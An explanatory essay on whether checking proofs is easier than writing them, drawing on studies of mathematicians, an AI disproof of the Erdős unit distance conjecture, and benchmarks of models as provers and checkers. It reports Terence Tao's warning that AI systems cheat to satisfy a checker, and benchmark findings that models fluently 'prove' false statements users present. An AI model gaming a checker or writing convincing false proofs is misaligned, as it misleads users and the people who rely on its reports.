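It also addresses only whether a statement is true. A checker that finds its own proof of the theorem about primes with remainder 1 has still not established whether the proof it was given is valid. If that proof is long and obscure, judging it might take more work than finding a better one.

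### How mathematicians check proofs

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, observed how often checkers have to fill gaps. He asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory, a field in which none of them did research. Four arguments, supposedly written by students, were meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The other four were harder, like those an expository journal might publish. The mathematicians had 45 minutes for these, and only two of the eight got through all four.

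They read 225 statements whose validity they could reasonably judge:

| What the mathematician did | Statements |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once | 122 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |
| Was unsure at first, then found a reason to accept it | 77 |

In 15 of the 77 cases, the mathematician in effect constructed a small proof. For example, one argument included, without explanation, the claim that a number leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 can't be a perfect square. One participant squared 2k + 1, got 4(k² + k) + 1, and concluded that odd squares always leave remainder 1. In another 33 cases the mathematician gave an informal reason without working out the details, and 10 explanations didn't fit any category.

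The mathematicians accepted the remaining 19 statements only because they had looked at examples. One accepted the claim that 3 to an even power, plus 1, always leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8, after computing only 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, but he could have accepted a false one in the same way. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have wanted only a high degree of confidence, or may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof.

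These results show that checking involves proving, since the mathematicians had to find a reason for about a third of the statements. They give much less support to the claim that checking is as hard as finding a proof. Only 15 of the 225 statements led to anything like a proof, these proofs were short, and the main idea was already in the argument. Even so, small gaps sometimes stopped an expert. One of the harder arguments was a valid proof from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and four of the eight mathematicians could not settle whether one of its steps was justified. They might have settled it with more time, since checking a proof can take a mathematician weeks.

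People don't always describe their own checking accurately, so Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs on a screen. The two groups took about the same time, but the mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians.

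Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for justifications that had been left out of the proof. To test this, they counted how often a reader's eyes went back to the previous line and then returned in the flawed proof about primes with remainder 1. The mathematicians did this about 15 more times for steps that needed an unstated justification than for steps that did not. For students the difference was 5. All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, while 8 of the 18 students accepted it. These results fit the idea that good checkers put more effort into reconstructing what is missing, although eye movements don't show what someone is thinking.

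### How much a proof may leave out

Even after a checker has filled a gap, it may be unclear whether the author was allowed to leave it. In one of Weber's student arguments, the author concludes directly from n × n = 3x that 3 divides n. All eight mathematicians noticed that this step follows from the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one could not say. They agreed on the mathematics but didn't know whether the student's class had already proved that theorem.

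The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study also disagreed. They unanimously rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the other three. Some of their objections were about style, such as the order of the steps, and others were mathematical. One mathematician said a calculus proof probably worked, but it wasn't clear which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function it used.

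If such disagreements arise because some readers overlook a problem, pointing it out should settle them. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) ran a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, in which 109 research mathematicians judged one proof in undergraduate calculus and disagreed substantially. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most still accepted it. Applied mathematicians were also more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. Both findings suggest that the mathematicians had different standards, and not just that some had read more carefully.

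Mathematicians do agree on ordinary, well-written proofs, so a checker can have a fairly definite target there. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. They disagreed about the other two, which were unusual. A computer-assisted proof convinced 62%, and a proof consisting of a picture convinced 39%. When a proof leaves out something that only some readers would accept, a checker can't determine the right verdict just by being good at filling gaps.

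### Proofs that one reader cannot settle

All of these experiments used short proofs. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify a long one, Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, as a whole. The Indian Express reports that, according to Hales, writing a formal proof with every gap closed took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. This is more than a referee would need, because a formal proof also spells out steps that nobody doubts. The referees' difficulties may also have had as much to do with the large computer calculations as with omitted steps. But they had the complete written argument, and that was not enough to make checking it manageable.

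Mathematics succeeds even though a single reader often can't be certain that a proof is valid. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, explained that a proof is a message, and that mathematicians decide whether to believe the theorem through a social process. Colleagues hear the argument first, and if they find it interesting and believable, the author circulates a draft. Referees then read it, followed by a wider audience after publication. Some readers restate the proof in their own terms, generalise it or use the theorem in other work. If no contradiction appears, confidence in the theorem grows.

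On this account, publication doesn't show that someone has checked every step. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which were ignored. Even theorems that attracted attention could have bad proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood didn't find the fatal flaw until eleven years later.

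They also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. At least one of the proofs had to be wrong, and each group was highly motivated to find an error in the other's proof, but neither found one. There was no progress until a third group produced a new proof that supported the American result. This case supports the view that checking can be as hard as proving, because producing another proof turned out to be more practical than finding the error in an existing one. It is only one anecdote, though, and the proofs involved unusually complicated calculations.

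De Millo and colleagues wanted to show that formal verification of computer programs was bound to fail because nobody would read or discuss such proofs. A critic who replied in *Letter to the Editor* thought their observations about proof were excellent but their conclusions about programs were wrong. Their remark that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct errors is also less true now that programs like Lean can check proofs. But their description of informal proofs still helps explain why refereeing can look easier than it is. A referee usually reads a proof that has survived earlier discussion, and later readers may catch what the referee misses. A model that has to certify a new proof by itself can't rely on earlier discussion or later readers.

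### Fluent writing used to be a clue

Mathematicians also save effort by using clues about whether a proof is worth reading closely. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. Four said they are more inclined to assume a dubious-looking step is wrong if a student wrote it. One said he would never finish grading if he gave every student the benefit of the doubt he gives colleagues.

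The quality of the writing was a similar clue, but Terence Tao thinks AI has made it unreliable. Suppose a reader receives 100 proofs, half of them valid, and that 30 of the flawed proofs and 5 of the valid ones are badly written. If the reader sets aside the badly written proofs, 65 remain, of which 45 (69%) are valid and 20 are flawed. If a model had written all 100 fluently, the reader would have to check all of them, including 50 flawed ones. No single proof would be harder to check, but the reader would have to check more proofs and find more of the errors in the mathematics itself.

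Tao also warned in Live Science that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to achieve a goal they are given. If the goal is to satisfy a checker, this is close to the adversarial case in the discussion of Wentworth's post, because a convincing but invalid argument can get the same score as a valid one.

Without these clues, gaps are also harder to interpret. Human authors usually leave out steps that they have worked out and expect readers to be able to fill in. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that AI-generated proofs might not be written with human readers in mind. A model may write "clearly" because the step is routine, or because proofs often contain that word at such a point. The checker can't tell which without trying to prove the step.

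## The view that refuting is easy and certifying is hard

On the third view, how hard it is to check a proof depends on the verdict. A checker that finds one fatal flaw can reject the proof and stop reading, but it has to go through the whole proof before accepting it. For a proof with m steps:

valid ⇔ every step from 1 to m holds

flawed ⇔ at least one step from 1 to m fails

A step "fails" here only if its error is fatal.

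The evidence for a rejection can therefore be short. A checker can name one step and show why it doesn't follow, much as a certificate for a problem in NP lets anyone confirm a "yes". An acceptance usually comes with no such evidence. The checker can only report that it found nothing wrong in any step, and anyone who doubts this has to check the proof again.

The difference in difficulty between refuting and certifying matters little for a formal proof, which a program can check. In an informal proof, the checker could misjudge any step, and the risk of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps.

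### Forty steps

Suppose a checker accepts a 40-step proof only if it has no objection to any step. If it wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it will reject about 55% of valid 40-step proofs (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

Now suppose that one of the 40 steps is fatally flawed and that the checker misses such a flaw 30% of the time. The proof passes if the checker misses the flaw and also raises no false alarm about the other 39 steps, which has probability 0.30 × 0.98³⁹, or about 14%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

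| Steps in the proof | Valid proofs accepted | Proofs with one flaw accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 25% |
| 40 | 45% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |

The checker rejects 86% of the flawed 40-step proofs, but this overstates how well it finds flaws. It flags the flawed step in 70% of the proofs, and rejects another 16% only because it wrongly flags a sound step.

The ratio between the two columns is 0.98 / 0.30, or about 3.3, at every length, so an acceptance always multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 3.3. But as proofs get longer, acceptances become rare and rejections become almost uninformative. At 100 steps, the checker rejects 87% of valid proofs and 96% of flawed ones.

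The checker could recheck every step it flags and reject the step only if it flags it again. If the two checks are independent, it wrongly rejects only 0.04% of sound steps, and 98% of valid 40-step proofs pass. However, it then catches a flaw only 49% of the time, so about half of the proofs with one flaw also pass.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the checker's errors are independent. A checker that misreads a definition may object to ten steps at once. If false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer proofs, and more than 45% of valid proofs pass. If the checker repeats its first mistake, a second look helps less than calculated. Many bad proofs also have several fatal flaws, which makes them easier to reject. With three flaws, the checker has a less than 3% chance of missing them all.

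### Why spot checks don't help

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a result in complexity theory, seems to offer a way around reading every step. It shows that an author can rewrite any formal proof in a special encoding that is at most polynomially longer. A checker then reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. A correct encoding always passes, but if the statement has no proof within a given length limit, any text the author submits fails at least half the time. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting such a text to less than one in a million.

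This works because the encoding spreads the proof out so that no text can come close to passing unless a proof exists. Roughly speaking, an author can't confine an error to one place. In a 40-step proof written in ordinary prose, however, step 23 can be flawed while the other 39 steps look exactly as they would in a valid proof. A checker that reads three steps at random has a 7.5% chance of reading the flawed one.

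Someone would have to write a formal proof before producing the encoding, and a program like Lean could check that proof directly. In its basic form, the theorem also guarantees only that the checker will probably reject statements that have no proof, so a bad proof of a true statement could still pass.

### Refuting a proof and refuting a statement

A false statement has no valid proof, so a checker that refutes the statement has refuted every purported proof of it, even without knowing where the flaws are. But refuting a statement means proving its negation, and whether that is easy depends on the negation.

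Two examples come from *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of false statements made by altering competition problems. One is based on a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem about a polynomial P with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For a fixed number k smaller than the degree of P, the problem assumes that whenever a real polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₀ divides P, the product of the coefficients a₀ to aₖ is zero. Contestants had to prove that P has a nonreal root. In the altered version, the claim to prove is that all of P's roots are real.

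The polynomial P = x² + 1, with k = 1, refutes the altered version. No real polynomial of degree 1 divides P, so only constants are left, and for them a₁ is zero. The assumption therefore holds, but the roots of P are i and −i. The refutation takes a few lines, whereas the original problem needed an olympiad proof.

The other problem asks for all functions f from the integers at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The altered version claims that a nonzero solution exists. No single example can refute this, so the checker has to prove that the zero function is the only solution, which amounts to solving the original problem.

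A claim that something holds in every case is therefore the kind most likely to have a cheap refutation. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. In 1966 Lander and Parkin published a counterexample that they had found by computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can check this with pen and paper, without trusting Lander and Parkin or knowing how they found the numbers. Finding the refutation was not so easy, though, and nearly two centuries passed before anyone did.

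### A counterexample that needed a proof

Some conjectures that cover every case still could not be refuted by a finite counterexample. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Placing the points in a row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found an arrangement with slightly more, and conjectured that the largest possible number, u(n), is at most n^(1+o(1)). That is, for every ε > 0, u(n) is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

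A drawing of a thousand points with surprisingly many unit distances wouldn't contradict the conjecture, which only restricts what happens when n is large. Refuting it requires a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many point sets, of ever larger size, each with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. That is also a claim about infinitely many cases, so it needs a proof.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an internal general-purpose model had produced such a proof. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3) pairs, so it hadn't ruled out a counterexample.

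The construction generalises Erdős's, which uses a square grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we include changes of sign and order, there are 16 ways to move from one grid point to another at distance √65. Most points of a large grid therefore have 16 others at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1105, which allows 32 moves. Erdős used more primes as the grid grew, but the number of moves grows too slowly to raise the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

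The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, and algebraic number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, called number fields. The model used fields in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and let f grow. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

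1. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into 2f factors in the number field. Combining these factors in different ways produces at least uᶠ numbers, for some constant u, whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. These numbers are the moves.
2. Take a lattice, the equivalent of the grid, and keep the points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. Adding a move to a point changes every coordinate by exactly 1, so a point that isn't too close to the boundary lands on another point of the set.
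3. Keep only one coordinate of every point. This gives a set in the ordinary plane. No two points merge, and every move still covers a distance of 1.

Counting then gives at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ / 2 pairs at unit distance, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of such pairs is at least ½ · n^(log B / log A), where n is the number of points. This exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f.

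B is larger than A if there are enough moves and the lattice points aren't too thinly spread. The argument therefore needs an infinite sequence of number fields in which the prime keeps splitting while the root discriminant, which controls the spacing of the lattice, stays bounded. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences with a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

Nobody could check this counterexample by drawing it and counting. With the constants in the short version, the exponent 1 + δ is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need more than 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+δ) exceeded the 2n pairs of a square grid. According to OpenAI, Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who wrote the short version, later showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with that value, n has to be about 3 × 10²¹ before n^(1.014) reaches 2n.

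### How mathematicians checked the disproof

The mathematicians had to certify a proof to accept this refutation. The model wrote its argument in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the argument because he knew the relevant number theory, and he writes in the companion paper that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang, a coauthor of the paper, thinks the checking went fairly smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. He adds that people may have been less willing to check the details if it had been somewhat longer.

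The right background also mattered for checking the disproof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, writes in the same paper that he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail.

Other researchers have since translated the argument into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version produced by an AI system. This version takes two earlier theorems about number fields as given, and the researchers compared the statements of both with the original sources by hand. A separate formal version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

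The companion paper confirmed the result and simplified the proof. The model had used many primes at once and had to control how all of them split. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, which removes a delicate part of the argument. The paper also identifies earlier work with closely related ideas, and Melanie Matchett Wood criticises the model's write-up for not citing it properly. Thomas Bloom considers the original proof completely valid but thinks the people who worked on it improved it significantly.

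This case is stronger evidence that checking is easier than proving than it is that refuting is easy. Experts needed little time to check an argument that had eluded mathematicians for almost 80 years. But Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one. If she is right, the hard part was deciding to look, since few people doubted the conjecture. She also warns that the success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. In her view, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

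Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He writes that he was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he stresses that he isn't claiming this happened. Several experts also told Scientific American that a proof would have been much richer mathematically (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). According to the blog post *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Gowers was still looking in August for an explanation of why the most notable results by language models tend to be examples or counterexamples.

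### Finding counterexamples to programs

If models are good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, they might also be good at refuting flawed solutions. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with programs, because a computer can check a counterexample to a program automatically. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect programs submitted to contests on the website Codeforces. Given the problem and the incorrect program, the model has to produce an input for which the program gives the wrong output.

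For example, suppose a program has to find the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. It starts with a best sum of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. This works for most lists, but for the list −3, −1 the program prints 0 instead of −1. Once someone suggests this input, the error is easy to confirm.

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the test, found a valid counterexample for about 9% of the programs, though Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 could solve an estimated 44.0% of the problems and found counterexamples for 5.8% of the programs, or 8.6% when it could run code and try again. Also showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%.

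These models were already told that the program was wrong, so they only had to supply the evidence. As with subset sum, that evidence is easy to check but can be very hard to find. This is a problem for the third view, because the argument that one flaw is enough shows only that a refutation can be short.

The comparison with solving is less clear than it appears. Sinha and colleagues estimated how many problems the models could solve from the models' Codeforces ratings and the problems' difficulty ratings, rather than measuring it directly. They also chose programs whose errors were hard to find, removing 58 that failed on randomly generated inputs and favouring those that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant found a counterexample. The median program passed 17 tests before failing. A model might well do better at refuting ordinary incorrect programs than at solving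 the problems.

The results are also from February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the 9% figure is probably out of date. Subtle errors are probably still hard to find for the same reason, even if current models find many more of them.

### Asking models to prove false statements

More recent tests measure whether models notice that a statement is false when a user asks them to prove it. The BrokenMath benchmark contains 504 such statements. A model with access to the solutions generated them from 2025 competition problems, and a former IMO medallist refined them and discarded any that were meaningless or too obviously false. Another model sorted the responses by whether the tested model disproved the statement, only noticed that it was false, proved the original theorem without mentioning the change, or "proved" the false statement. Its labels matched human labels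 on 95% of a sample of 250 responses.

GPT-5 did best, but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%. Petrov and colleagues also split the proof problems by whether the model could solve the original version. GPT-5 gave a false proof for 47.7% of the problems it couldn't solve and for 21.5% of those it could. So for some of the problems it could solve, GPT-5 had produced a proof of the original theorem, but still accepted an altered statement that contradicts the theorem when asked to prove that statement. Another model had graded the original proofs, so some of those counted as correct may be wrong.

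Part of this failure comes from how the request is worded. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check first whether the statement was correct, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from responses that proved the original theorem without pointing out that the user's version was false.

BrokenArXiv repeats the test with research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how researchers altered 87 statements from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it can't prove it. The same researchers had models write proofs for the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad:

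| Model | Olympiad score | False research statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The two columns cover different mathematics, so the difference between them doesn't show that refuting is harder than proving. Still, GPT-5.4 claimed to prove most of the false research statements, even though it wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs. GPT-5.5 did much better only one version later, so this weakness may be easier to fix than REFUTE's results suggest.

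Neither benchmark directly tests checking, because the models had to write proofs instead of judging them. The BrokenArXiv scores could overstate how well models refute statements, since a model can pass just by admitting that it can't find a proof. They could also understate it, because a model that would recognise a false statement if asked may go along with a user who presents it as true. But a prover that "proves" false statements makes checking hard, because some of those statements have no simple counterexample, so the checker has to find the flaw in a fluent argument or disprove its conclusion.

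### A reported flaw also needs checking

Another reply to the view that refuting is easy is that a reported flaw is itself a claim and may be wrong. The checker discussed earlier objects to 2% of sound steps and catches 70% of flaws. Given 100 proofs of 40 steps each, of which 30 are valid and 70 have one flaw each, it raises about 128 objections, of which 49 are correct and 79 are false alarms. Someone has to separate the correct objections from the false alarms, and how long this takes depends on what the objections look like.

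Suppose a proof relies on the lemma that n² + n + 41 is prime for every non-negative integer n. This is true for n from 0 to 39. If the checker reports that n = 40 gives 1681 = 41², anyone can confirm within a minute that the lemma is false, without trusting the checker. Some model graders nevertheless penalise even a correct counterexample. It may take a little longer to work out whether the flaw is fatal to the proof. If the proof only uses the lemma for n below 40, the author can restrict the lemma to those values.

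Other reports take more work to confirm. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines wrong answers to the First Proof problems and lists fabricated citations and smuggled premises among the failures. A reader can often quickly find out that a cited paper doesn't exist. If it does exist, the reader may have to read it to check whether it contains the theorem in the form the proof needs. To confirm a smuggled premise, the reader has to show that the argument depends on an assumption that neither the problem nor an earlier step provides.

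The report "this step is unjustified" is probably the hardest to check. To show that it is wrong, someone has to prove the step. Failing to prove the step doesn't show that the report is right, because a better mathematician might succeed. Four of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study got stuck in this way on a step of a valid published proof. GPT-5.5 also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs that Kong and colleagues gave it, so users can't assume that such an objection is correct.

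A checker could avoid most false alarms by reporting only flaws that come with a counterexample. But it would then miss flawed steps whose conclusions are true. For example, the pattern-spotting proof about p² + 2 claims without explanation that the pattern continues. If the checker asks for a reason instead, the prover may add an argument about remainders, which the checker then has to certify.

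## Do the same models check better than they prove?

If checking is easier than proving, a model should do better at judging proofs than at writing them. Several studies have measured both skills in the same models and reached different conclusions, partly because a success rate at writing proofs is hard to compare with a success rate at giving yes-or-no verdicts.

### Three models check their own solutions

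*Hard2Verify* provides the most direct test. It uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the IMO. Annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

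Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the solve rate, which is the share of steps the annotators had marked correct, with the verification rate, which is the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the annotators'. For all three models, the verification rate exceeded the solve rate on all but a few problems. The researchers concluded that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the best provers to identify errors reliably.

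### The bar is low

If s is the share of correct steps, then:

verification rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

A checker that calls every step correct without reading any of them has an accuracy of exactly s, the prover's solve rate. To beat that rate, a checker only has to flag more flawed steps than correct ones.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, of which six are correct. A checker that flags one of the four flawed steps and accepts the other nine has a verification rate of 70%, higher than the solve rate of 60%, even though it misses three of the four errors.

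The researchers also ran 29 checkers on the solutions of all three models, and the published rates show that a checker can pass this test while missing most flawed steps. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% of the correct steps and rejected only 10.1% of the flawed ones, but it still agreed with the annotators on about 61% of all steps, which is more than 58%. Of the 23 general language models among the checkers, 22 agreed with the annotators on more than 58% of steps. The exception was the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, at about 55%.

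GPT-5, one of the strongest checkers, accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the flawed ones, so it agreed with the annotators on about 88% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them on about 75% but missed more than half of the flawed steps.

The comparison also depends on counting steps rather than whole solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were. A checker can then do well by rejecting everything:

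| Checker | Steps judged correctly | Whole solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 58% | 21% |
| Rejects everything | 42% | 79% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 92% |

Some of the verdicts behind GPT-5's 92% were right for the wrong reason. The model rejected 94% of the flawed solutions, but when the researchers asked it directly for the first wrong step, it found that step in only 63% of them.

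The weaker checkers failed by marking almost every step as correct. The models' ranking as checkers roughly followed how well they solve very hard problems, so the researchers suggest that a checker may need a baseline level of solving ability. This fits with their other conclusion only if checking requires some, but not all, of the skill needed to write a proof.

### Proving and checking advanced mathematics

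Kong and colleagues measured both skills on harder material and with newer models. The proving test has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The checking test has 888 proofs written by models. Experts with PhD-level training labelled each proof and located its errors. The models tested as checkers received only the problem and the proof, without a reference solution.

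Kong and colleagues scored the checkers in two ways. One score counts only the verdict. For the other, a separate model compared the checker's explanation with the experts' notes, and gave a correct rejection full credit only if the checker had found the relevant errors. The table shows four of the models, with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting:

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
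|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate problems proved | 64.5% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| Doctoral-level problems proved | 48.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 17.8% |
| TPR, verdict only | 78.9 | 78.1 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
| TNR, verdict only | 73.3 | 70.6 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| Balanced F1, verdict only | 76.0 | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.4 |
| TPR, with reasons | 78.9 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| TNR, with reasons | 55.1 | 55.8 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
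| Balanced F1, with reasons | 64.9 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Refuting flawed proofs does not appear to be easy for models. Claude and Gemini rejected fewer than half of the flawed proofs, and no model in the study had a true negative rate (TNR), the share of flawed proofs rejected, above 74%.

The lower TNR in the "with reasons" rows is an average score rather than a share of proofs, because a correct rejection with poor reasons still got half credit. GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 75% of the available credit (55.1 / 73.3), and Claude's earned about 92%. Claude therefore usually found the relevant errors when it correctly rejected a proof, although it rejected few.

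This makes it difficult to say which model is the better checker. An acceptance from Claude multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by only about 1.6, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.5. A rejection multiplies the odds that the proof is flawed by TNR / (1 − TPR), which is about 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 10.5 for Claude. An editor who wants to discard bad submissions without losing good ones might prefer Claude, while someone who has to rely on a proof that passes the check should prefer GPT-5.5.

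### Too strict and too lenient

Kong and colleagues examined the errors of two checkers in detail:

| | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 95 | 17 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 112 | 251 |

Of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms, 94 were attributed to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Intern-S2, a smaller open model, rarely made this mistake but accepted more than twice as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5.

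GPT-5.5 may have been following its instructions, since the prompt told every checker to "judge conservatively" when a step was plausible but under-justified. Researchers can push a checker to be much stricter. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to pretend it knows little mathematics and not to fill in any gaps itself.

The labels could also make lenient checkers look worse than they are. A proof counts as correct only if the experts found neither a fatal nor a recoverable error. A proof whose only defect is a slip in notation therefore counts as flawed, although a referee might well accept it and ask for a correction. This probably doesn't explain most of the false acceptances. More than 80% of the flawed proofs that each checker accepted contained what Kong and colleagues call reasoning or structural errors, such as circular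 arguments, unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments. But some of those errors may have been small enough to fix.

Of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, 41 had the wrong objective from the start, such as trying to refute a true statement, and only 2 had structural errors. But as a checker, it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. Kong and colleagues infer that a model's ability to avoid an error in its own proofs doesn't necessarily help it detect the same error in another proof. That may be right, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Weaker provers make more structural errors (Intern-S2 made 18), so GPT-5.5 had more of them to miss as a checker. A better test would be to measure the share of each type of error that it caught.

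Strictness also varies with the task. *VerifierBench* (2026), which includes OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Every model had a lower TPR than TNR, meaning it rejected valid work at a higher rate than it accepted invalid work. Astra came first with a normalised balanced accuracy of 62.1, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was very lenient with proofs, came second with 54.0. Writing a checking program is different from reading a proof, so Astra's score is weak evidence of how well it would judge proofs.

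### Do better provers make better checkers?

The proving test and the checking test mostly used different problems, but they shared 31 at doctoral level. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills on these. They tested eleven models, counting GPT-5.5 twice because they ran it at two reasoning settings. Each wrote four proofs per problem and judged 91 existing proofs. The checking scores below take reasons into account:

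| Model | Proofs correct | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 62.1% | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37.1% | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

GLM-5.2 had the highest balanced F1 of all eleven, although it proved far less than GPT-5.5. To measure the overall relationship, Kong and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across the eleven models, the correlations with proving were:

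- 0.784 for rejecting flawed proofs (TNR),
- −0.492 for accepting valid proofs (TPR),
- 0.214 for balanced F1.

Better provers were clearly better at rejecting flawed proofs but seemed worse at accepting valid ones. The two effects nearly cancel out in balanced F1.

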